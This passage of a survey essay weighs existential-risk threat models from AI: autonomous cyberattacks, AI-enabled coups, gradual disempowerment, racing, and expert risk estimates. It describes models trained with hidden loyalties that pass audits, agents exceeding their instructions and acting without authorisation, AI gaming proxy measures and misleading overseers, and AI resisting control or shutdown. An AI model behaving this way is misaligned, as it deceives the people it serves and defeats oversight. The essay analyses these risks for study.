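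However, the test lacked several barriers that a real attacker would face. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

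The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI expects that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Progress has also repeatedly been faster than AISI forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models improved faster still. The exact rate is uncertain because these estimates depend on only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. But in less than eight months, models went from succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to 12 of 12 on a much harder one.

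OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own models. Its Preparedness Framework sets out levels of dangerous capability, the highest of which is Critical, and the safeguards that each requires. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity", according to Goryachev's blog. It gives GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's assessment, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Admitting this danger made OpenAI's product harder to sell, which is a reason to trust the rating even though developers'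 ratings of their own models can be self-serving.

Breaking into a network is far from enough to kill millions of people. Bales notes that the WannaCry attack disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017 and cost it £92 million. To cause a catastrophe in Chin's sense, attackers would have to disable systems that people need to survive, such as electricity or water, across a wide area and for long enough that backups ran out. AISI's ranges provide little evidence about whether AI could do this. Cooling Tower is the most relevant range because it includes industrial equipment, but it simulates a single small site with weak defences.

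### How mass harm could become existential

An engineered pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors unable ever to rebuild. Even an attack that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, as Europe did after the Black Death killed at least a quarter of its population in the fourteenth century.

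Causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization would take much more than making a deadly virus. To cause extinction, the disease would have to reach nearly every isolated community and overcome quarantine, vaccines and natural resistance. To cause permanent collapse, it would have to do so much damage that the survivors could not restore agriculture and industry, even over centuries and with most of the world's books and tools still available. Causing either outcome with a cyberattack would be even harder, because it would leave most people alive and their knowledge intact.

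An attack could also cause existential harm indirectly. It might start a nuclear war between countries that blamed each other, or lead a frightened government to take emergency powers and never give them up. Harms could also compound one another, as in Bales's threat model. A cyberattack on hospitals during a pandemic would cause more deaths than one in a normal year. But each of these possibilities adds another step that might not happen. If a catastrophic attack had a 10% chance of occurring, and one such attack in fifty would lead to permanent collapse or dictatorship, the existential risk would be 0.2%.

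### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who tries to seize a country by force needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decrees, and a coup can fail if enough of them disobey. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If future systems surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, a small group or even one person might be able to use them to take over an established democracy.

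The simplest route is for a leader to replace people with AI. A president could order the army to adopt autonomous drones and robots, and have them follow the president's commands above all others. The president would then no longer need soldiers, who might refuse an illegal order. AI could also replace civil servants, police and intelligence officers, so the new regime could keep running even if most of the population refused to work for it.

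AI developers could reach the same result in secret. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to be loyal to them while it appears to serve the company's customers. An army might then buy military robots that run on this model. The robots would pass the army's tests and obey its officers until the conspirators told them to act. If the company used the model to help build later ones, the hidden loyalty could spread to them too.

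Conspirators could also gain an advantage from exclusive access to advanced AI. If AI systems automated AI research, a company with a small lead might soon have far better AI than anyone else. A few executives or officials could then have large numbers of AI systems work on weapons, hacking and political strategy. Their opponents would have nothing comparable, and might not know such AI existed. Exclusive access can support the other routes, for instance by helping a company's leaders hide an AI system's loyalty to them from auditors.

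Davidson and colleagues recommend several safeguards against each danger.

| What the plotters would need | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI systems that obey one leader | Developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, including when insiders ask. Governments ensure that no single person controls the AI systems in the armed forces. |
| Hidden loyalties | Outside experts audit models and the way developers train them. Developers protect models against tampering, and governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. |
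| Exclusive access | Developers share their best models with several independent bodies and disclose what the models can do. Governments oversee how the developers' own staff use them. |

Most of these safeguards have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, because a president who already commands a robot army can ignore a rule against having one. Rules based on legality can also fail, because an elected leader can change the law in small steps, each of which may look legitimate to an AI system deciding whether to help.

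Such a coup may be unlikely because it depends on armies and governments handing a great deal of power to machines, and many of the people who would lose that power are in a position to object. Generals, for example, have reason to avoid weapons that bypass them. But a country that expects its rivals to automate their armies may feel it has to do the same. Plotters also would not need to replace every soldier if a smaller automated force could capture the leadership and deter everyone else from intervening.

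Exclusive access also looks hard to keep at present. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not release it generally. By 30 April, AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use it. A lead of a few weeks would not help much in taking over a country. This could change if automated research let the leading company extend its lead, or if companies stopped releasing their best models, since outsiders would then find it hard to tell how large the lead was.

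The plotters also might not be able to trust their own AI. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong argued that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to rely on AI to carry out the coup, and would have few people to help them control it. AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions in real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Unreliable AI might discourage cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead anyway, and their coup could turn into an AI takeover.

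A successful coup would be a disaster for the country, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. For that, the regime would have to be permanent and control most of the world, or at least prevent the rest of it from flourishing. Past dictatorships have ended through revolt, foreign defeat or a struggle over the succession. AI could reduce the threat of revolt by making the regime less dependent on its people, and a dictator could instruct AI systems to preserve the regime after his death. Other countries would still constrain the regime. Bales points out that they continued to constrain the United States even at the height of its power after the Cold War. A coup could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe only if the country had a very large lead over every other country, or if there were a series of coups in several countries.

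### Who should have access to dangerous capabilities?

Developers already limit access to their most dangerous capabilities, as Shah and colleagues recommend. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities. Days later it offered vetted cybersecurity defenders a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that the standard models refused too many of their requests. Limiting access is a sensible way to hinder criminals, but it also lets one company decide who may use a powerful tool, while its own staff may have access to a stronger one.

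The conflict between restricting AI capabilities and sharing them is much less severe for biology than for hacking. Developers can tightly restrict detailed help with dangerous viruses because very few people need it, and giving it to more people would do little to prevent a coup. Hacking ability is useful to terrorists, coup plotters and the people trying to stop them. If only one company or government agency has the best hacking AI, other institutions can't use it to find flaws in their own systems before someone exploits them. But giving everyone access would also give it to criminals.

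Sharing a model with a limited number of independent organisations is a compromise. Ten organisations, such as rival companies, courts, legislatures and allied governments, might be enough to prevent any one of them from having a monopoly, and ten is far fewer than the millions who would have access after a public release. But each organisation adds risk. If each had a 1% chance per year of letting the model escape or fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one of the ten would do so in a given year would be almost 10%.

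Restrictions may also be short-lived. AISI found that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, though it did not know whether they would match the latest jumps as quickly. While the gap stays this small, restricting access gives both defenders and would-be plotters only a few months' head start. Those months would matter much more in a faster takeoff.

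Some safeguards against coups don't give terrorists more access to AI, because they apply to insiders. A developer can keep records of how its staff use its best models, require several people to approve any use without the normal safeguards, and let outside auditors inspect both the records and the models. These measures slow down research and need an enforcer who doesn't answer to the people under scrutiny. That independence is difficult to arrange when the head of government wants the exception.

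## How could catastrophe come about without a hostile AI or a malicious person?

People could lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions. A company replaces its staff with cheaper AI, a ministry lets AI draft its rules, and a government speeds up its AI programme because a rival has done so. Nobody involved wants a catastrophe, and each AI system may do roughly what its owner asks. Some researchers expect human influence to fade as institutions stop depending on people. Others worry more that many smaller harms could combine until society breaks down, or that competition could lead countries to accept dangers none would choose alone.

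### Institutions that no longer need people

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps, as AI takes over the work people do in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human workers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep those people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part, but AI removes that dependence.

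A government that raises 80% of its money by taxing people's work would lose 40% of its income if half the workers went on strike. Once AI does most of the work and taxes on human work supply only 20% of its revenue, the same strike would cost it 10%. The government may still fund schools and hospitals, but it can pay its bills without a skilled and healthy population.

The security forces and the civil service change in a similar way. The government automates its forces to save lives and money. Even if nobody is planning a coup, this removes the possibility that soldiers will refuse an order. Officials start using AI to write and apply the law, which becomes so complicated that citizens need AI to understand it. Elections continue, but the politicians who win them understand little of what the state does and have few ways to change it.

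Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms. The first could lead to the second, because people who have no say and contribute nothing that the state needs have little protection when someone finds a more profitable use for their land or electricity.

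Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other natural resources and often give their citizens little say. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so it depends on them far more than an automated state would.

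### Misleading measurements

Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might lose their reason to serve people. Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* explains how the people in charge might not notice. The post tells one story about influence-seeking AI and another about proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for what people want.

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. The police ask an AI system to halve the number of reports. It could prevent half the burglaries, or it could make reporting so tedious that only 300 victims bother. A system that learns by trial and error will choose whichever is easier. Christiano expects companies to raise profits in a similar way, by manipulating customers and regulators. He also expects legislators to pass laws that only seem to solve problems.

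For a while, people notice these failures and choose better measures. The police chief could survey residents instead of counting reports, for example. But as AI systems grow more complicated, people need AI to find the faults, and they have to judge that AI by some measure too. Christiano doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really will get richer for a time, and thoughtful people will disagree about whether the world is improving.

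This story depends on AI systems being misaligned, because they pursue the measure instead of what people meant by it. Gradual disempowerment depends less on misalignment, since even a perfectly obedient AI accountant replaces a human one, and the government loses a taxpayer it needed.

### Companies that cannot afford to slow down

Even if people noticed they were losing control, competition might keep them from acting. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines companies buying AI tools that recommend better business decisions. Managers find they can leave most of their work to the tools, and companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and other industries then trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without human workers. Critch calls this network a production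 web.

The web sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. Some countries demand detailed reports from the companies, but others loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The strict countries have to follow or lose their importance. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve humanity, people depend on them for basic needs. In the end, industry uses up or destroys resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

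Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one version AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate and keep up with the companies. He calls a process like this robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it continues even if different people or companies carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Likewise, making one AI company more careful may achieve little if another company takes its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

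If every company's AI served its shareholders well, the AIs would presumably bargain to protect the air those shareholders breathe. Critch argues that this protection would fail because boards would give away their control of the AIs bit by bit. At first, the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The checks make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells it to check less often. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the checks, but they fail to agree on this.

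That is a plausible way for owners to lose control of their companies, but a much weaker explanation of human extinction. A very rich economy could keep people alive with a tiny fraction of its output, so companies that did so would hardly fall behind. Critch's ending would require either that the boards fail to agree even to save their own lives, or that the AI systems be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

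### Harms that make one another worse

In Critch's story most people get steadily richer until near the end. The polycrisis threat model that Bales proposes is much more turbulent. It makes three claims:

- HARMS: AI causes several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- INTERACTION: together these do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
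- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports INTERACTION mainly by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. For example, AI might put many people out of work and make a few very rich. Bales draws on historical research by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to describe how inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a resentful public. The unrest leaves the government less able to do its job.

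Unrest can also make cyberattacks more damaging. If there are ten serious attacks a year and a well-run government stops nine of them, one succeeds. If unrest means that it stops only seven, three succeed, and the damage triples even though the attackers are no more skilled or numerous. If those attacks close factories, they cause more unemployment and more unrest.

Bales suggests three ways this could become an existential catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated, people could hand over most important decisions to competing AI systems, or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that it would otherwise have prevented. He assumes that no single actor dominates and that change stays slow enough for people to follow, but only in the early part of the scenario, so one actor could still come to dominate later.

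Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales notes that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms from AI, and that AI could make governments more capable. He leaves these possibilities aside because he is looking for ways things could go badly wrong. His case for INTERACTION therefore shows that harms can make one another worse, but not that this effect would be stronger than the helpful ones.

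In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission has almost no effect on its own.

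Her main example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Society might survive any one of these problems, but it can't survive all of them together.

If Kasirzadeh is right, many researchers are mistaken to treat disinformation or job losses as separate from existential risk. But she does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell whether a society is approaching one. The collapse would also have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment does not require a collapse, because trains and other services could keep running for centuries after people had lost all influence.

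### Racing and war

Competition can also cause a catastrophe much faster if countries or companies take risks to stay ahead. This danger is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because replacing one leader with another would not remove it.

Suppose two countries are developing powerful AI, and success is worth 100 points in total. They get 50 each if they move at the same speed. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing, is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one goes fast and 30% if both do. The table shows the average result for each country. For example, a country that goes fast alone has an 85% chance of getting 80 points, so its average is 68.

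| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 47.5, B gets 47.5 | A gets 17, B gets 68 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 68, B gets 17 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Going fast gets country A 68 points instead of 47.5 if B is careful, and 35 instead of 17 if B goes fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 35 points each, when they could have had 47.5 each if both had been careful. They also raise the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 30%.

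This result depends on how bad the leaders think a catastrophe would be. In the table, a catastrophe scores zero, only 20 points below coming second. If both countries instead count it as a loss of 300 points, being careful is better whatever the other country does. Against a careful rival, a country then gets 32.5 points on average by being careful and 23 by going fast. Against a fast rival, it loses 28 points on average by being careful and 55 by going fast. So leaders may stop racing if they come to believe the danger is large and would affect them too, but a leader who thinks there is no danger will still race.

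Governments have a motive to race. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the US administration regards leadership in AI as critical to military dominance, and that the Chinese state is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. But competition does not always lower safety standards. Critch cites research on other industries in which rivals raised their standards or settled in the middle. And OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, despite strong competition.

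Fear of falling behind could also start a war. Suppose that two countries are in a dispute worth 100 points, and that each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. Country A has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 40 points to it. In three years, better AI will give country B an 80% chance of winning. War would then be worth 70 points to B, so B would accept no less in a settlement, leaving A with at most 30. A therefore does better by attacking now. Both countries would prefer a lasting equal split to a war today, but B can't reliably promise to keep to it once it is stronger.

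A war between great powers could involve nuclear weapons. It could also make AI more dangerous, because armies that fear a faster enemy have a reason to let machines decide with less human oversight. In Christiano's story about influence-seeking AI, a war is one of the crises that could start the final chain of failures. Leaders might also try sabotage before resorting to war, and their rivals might not be able to tell whether they faced sabotage or the start of a war.

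### Why might people fail to correct course?

All these models depend on people letting things get much worse. Jedlička finds this implausible because, he argues, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back, such as protests, strikes and new political movements. People also respond to what they expect, as well as to what has already happened. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the belief that extremely advanced AI is about to arrive. This upheaval could come years before the AI, while governments still depend on workers and soldiers.

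His criticism is somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh does include resistance, though in her account citizens who resist surveillance provoke the government into more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. But Jedlička is right that these stories include little organised opposition, and that it is common in industrial history. He doesn't claim that opposition would necessarily make the world safer. It could lead to bans in some countries and rapid adoption in others, or to violent conflict.

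Correction might fail for several reasons. Christiano expects voters to sense that something is wrong and push for reform without knowing what to reform. Owners have more direct power than voters, but in Christiano's story, investors who try to use their profits to change the world are surrounded by advisers who mislead them into thinking they have succeeded. Bales adds that rich people may be protected from the harm and so have little reason to act. A government that slows down alone risks falling behind economically and militarily.

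Kulveit and colleagues put the most emphasis on how the economy, the state and culture affect one another. People today often use one of these to correct another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry or journalists expose a corrupt government. This works less well if AI is changing all three at once. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will hesitate to restrict them, and the public may form its opinion of the companies from AI-generated media. Kulveit and colleagues' remedies include measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems can acquire, and strengthening the ways people steer institutions.

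Recent events support both sides. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an outside investigation and stronger monitoring at OpenAI, which suggests that people do respond to a visible failure. However, METR's investigators relied on imperfect AI to read the agents' transcripts, a small example of the problem Christiano describes, that people need AI to check AI. He also warns that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that shows how dangerous the larger system has become.

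Evidence about voters was mildly reassuring in early 2025. Bales reported that AI-written text was roughly as persuasive as human writing, but that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results. This evidence cannot show whether gradual disempowerment will happen, because people still do most of the work that governments depend on. A better test would be whether governments become less responsive to voters as their income from human labour falls. That would take years to observe, and by then the change might be harder to reverse.

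### Could people take back control later?

Gradual disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be effectively irreversible, because people would have lost the money, force and cultural influence they would need to undo it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the situation to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. People could not easily dismiss them all, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the employees would be powerful enough to stop them.

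The comparison assumes the employees would resist. If AI systems remained obedient, their owners could order them to hand back control, and the main obstacle would be getting the owners to agree. Competition makes that difficult but not impossible, and agreement might become easier once people were rich and could see what they had lost. The claim that the loss of control would be permanent is much stronger if the AI systems are misaligned, or if a small group of owners benefits from keeping things as they are.

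Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on *What failure looks like*, doubts that the world would stay long in the condition Christiano describes. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, their remaining influence would soon disappear too. He can imagine a mixed outcome, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army remained under human control.

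Christiano largely accepted that the gradual stage could be brief. He described it in detail because he thought it contained the last chance to prevent the catastrophe, and he expected an AI takeover to follow soon after, perhaps within about a year. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would align AI with its users' intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

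## How likely are these catastrophes, and why do experts disagree?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 50%. Most of them come from surveys or from one researcher's judgement. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)" (probability of doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that not all of them mean human extinction by it.

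### What surveys have found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals to take part in a survey, and it published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

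In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of debate, the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
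|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 10% |

Even researchers who worry about AI disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to assume that AI caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were, including takeover by a superintelligence, war and misuse. As a group, respondents rated no scenario clearly more likely than the rest, and they had little confidence in their answers.

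Some current and former AI company employees now give much higher estimates than the surveys do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects these three estimates, which can't be ranked because their deadlines and assumptions differ. Paul Christiano, who once expected alignment to go well enough to avoid catastrophe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

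### Why the numbers are weak evidence

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by counting fires in similar houses, but an estimate of the risk from AI depends on which past cases one treats as similar. No earlier technology has destroyed humanity, which suggests a low risk. But weaker societies have often lost their independence after meeting much more powerful ones, which suggests a high risk. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no data can show which is right.

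Good forecasters can partly make up for this by building a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later checks them, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. In 2026 its questions included the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Accurate predictions about the next year are some reason to trust forecasters, but weak evidence that they can predict an event that has never happened.

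Small differences in wording can greatly change researchers' answers. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2042 and the second by 2098, though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In a different survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their worries, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. As Portfolio points out, this doesn't contradict AI Impacts,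 because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about other things.

Readers can also mistake what a number refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted what share of its members would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average prediction was 23%. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader objected. The two are different, because someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid path would give a zero probability that most of the panel would choose it.

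Some surveys also set a low bar for "catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Examples of a catastrophic outcome included $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the cost Carlsmith gives for Hurricane Katrina. These estimates therefore aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' result, though they sound far more alarming.

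The choice of respondents matters at least as much. When researchers put a version of AI Impacts' question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap with the 2023 survey partly to the kind of people who choose to attend, though the wording also differed and AI had advanced since then. Interviews with company staff have a similar problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found people for its 2026 video series through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

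AI Impacts' sample is much broader, but nine in ten of the people it invited did not reply. About 51% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If only 20% of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%. The survey could also understate concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. Its respondents answered before the Hugging Face attack.

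These surveys show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but they can't establish whether the true risk is 1% or 20%.

### Why experts don't converge

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what people know. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, later wrote that he noticed nobody there with substantial machine learning expertise. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

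Many AI experts may not know the arguments about risk. Only 21% of those in one survey had heard of instrumental convergence, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a second-hand summary. It also reports that the people most familiar with safety theory are the most worried. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

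Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had read the same work. Two well-informed people may both expect very powerful AI but disagree about whether controlling it will be easy or nearly impossible. Breaking the question into parts helps to find disagreements like this.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one of these two premises has to be false, and the paper describes two ways in which each could fail.

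- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

"AI Survival Stories" considers four ways humanity might survive advanced AI and finds problems with all of them. A technical plateau looks doubtful because progress has been fast and has attracted huge investment. A ban would require rival countries to give up a technology they all want. Alignment would not require AI to love humanity, but even an indifferent system may compete with people for resources or resist their control. Oversight relies on fallible people and shutdown switches, and would have to keep working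 as AI improved.

To estimate the risk, they treat the four as successive layers of protection. Someone might give technical barriers a 10% chance of saving humanity, a ban 20% if there are no such barriers, alignment 50% if neither of those saves us, and oversight 40% if everything else fails. Out of 1,000 possible futures, technical barriers would then save humanity in 100, a ban in 180 of the remaining 900, alignment in 360 of the remaining 720, and oversight in 144 of the remaining 360. Humanity is destroyed in the other 216, so the risk is 21.6%.

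The table shows this person, whom the philosophers call an "alignment fan", beside four others.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
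| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each layer, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. To get below 5%, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will hold would still need to think there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will succeed.

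Each number in the calculation is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the layers need not be independent, but this is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of the four layers has a 20% chance of failing if safety is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. The chance that all four fail is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or about 21%. This is higher than the 6.25% you would get by multiplying the layers' average failure rates of 50%, because the first failure is a sign that safety is hard, which makes the next failure more likely.

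The layers can also be linked in a helpful way. A serious accident caused by poor oversight might persuade governments to impose a ban.

The 5% figure depends on some debatable choices. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, so even a small continuing risk adds up. A steady risk of 0.1% a year becomes 63% over a thousand years. Someone estimating the risk for this century could accept all their arguments and still give a much lower number. The figure also depends on how the layers are counted. If the moderate optimist treated the two plateaus as one layer with a 50% chance of success, the risk would double from 6.25% to 12.5%.

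The framework covers AI with dangerous goals better than the other threat models. An obedient AI could still help a terrorist make a weapon, or replace the workers governments depend on, so alignment would not remove those dangers. An AI that took over the world's governments but left people free in their private lives would not count as destroying humanity under this framework, although it would be a takeover.

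### The case for scepticism

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet. It could transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from it. They expect adoption to be slowest in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They also think a model that scores well on tests has little power until people connect it to important systems, and that companies have good reasons to check that it is reliable first. They therefore think there will be time to notice and fix problems. They prefer measures that help society absorb shocks, and they worry that keeping AI in a few hands would create its own dangers.

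Sceptics also doubt that AI can keep improving fast enough to escape control. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence would run into physical limits and scarce resources. Chips are getting harder to improve, and each new discovery takes more research effort than the last. He says that predicting such growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.

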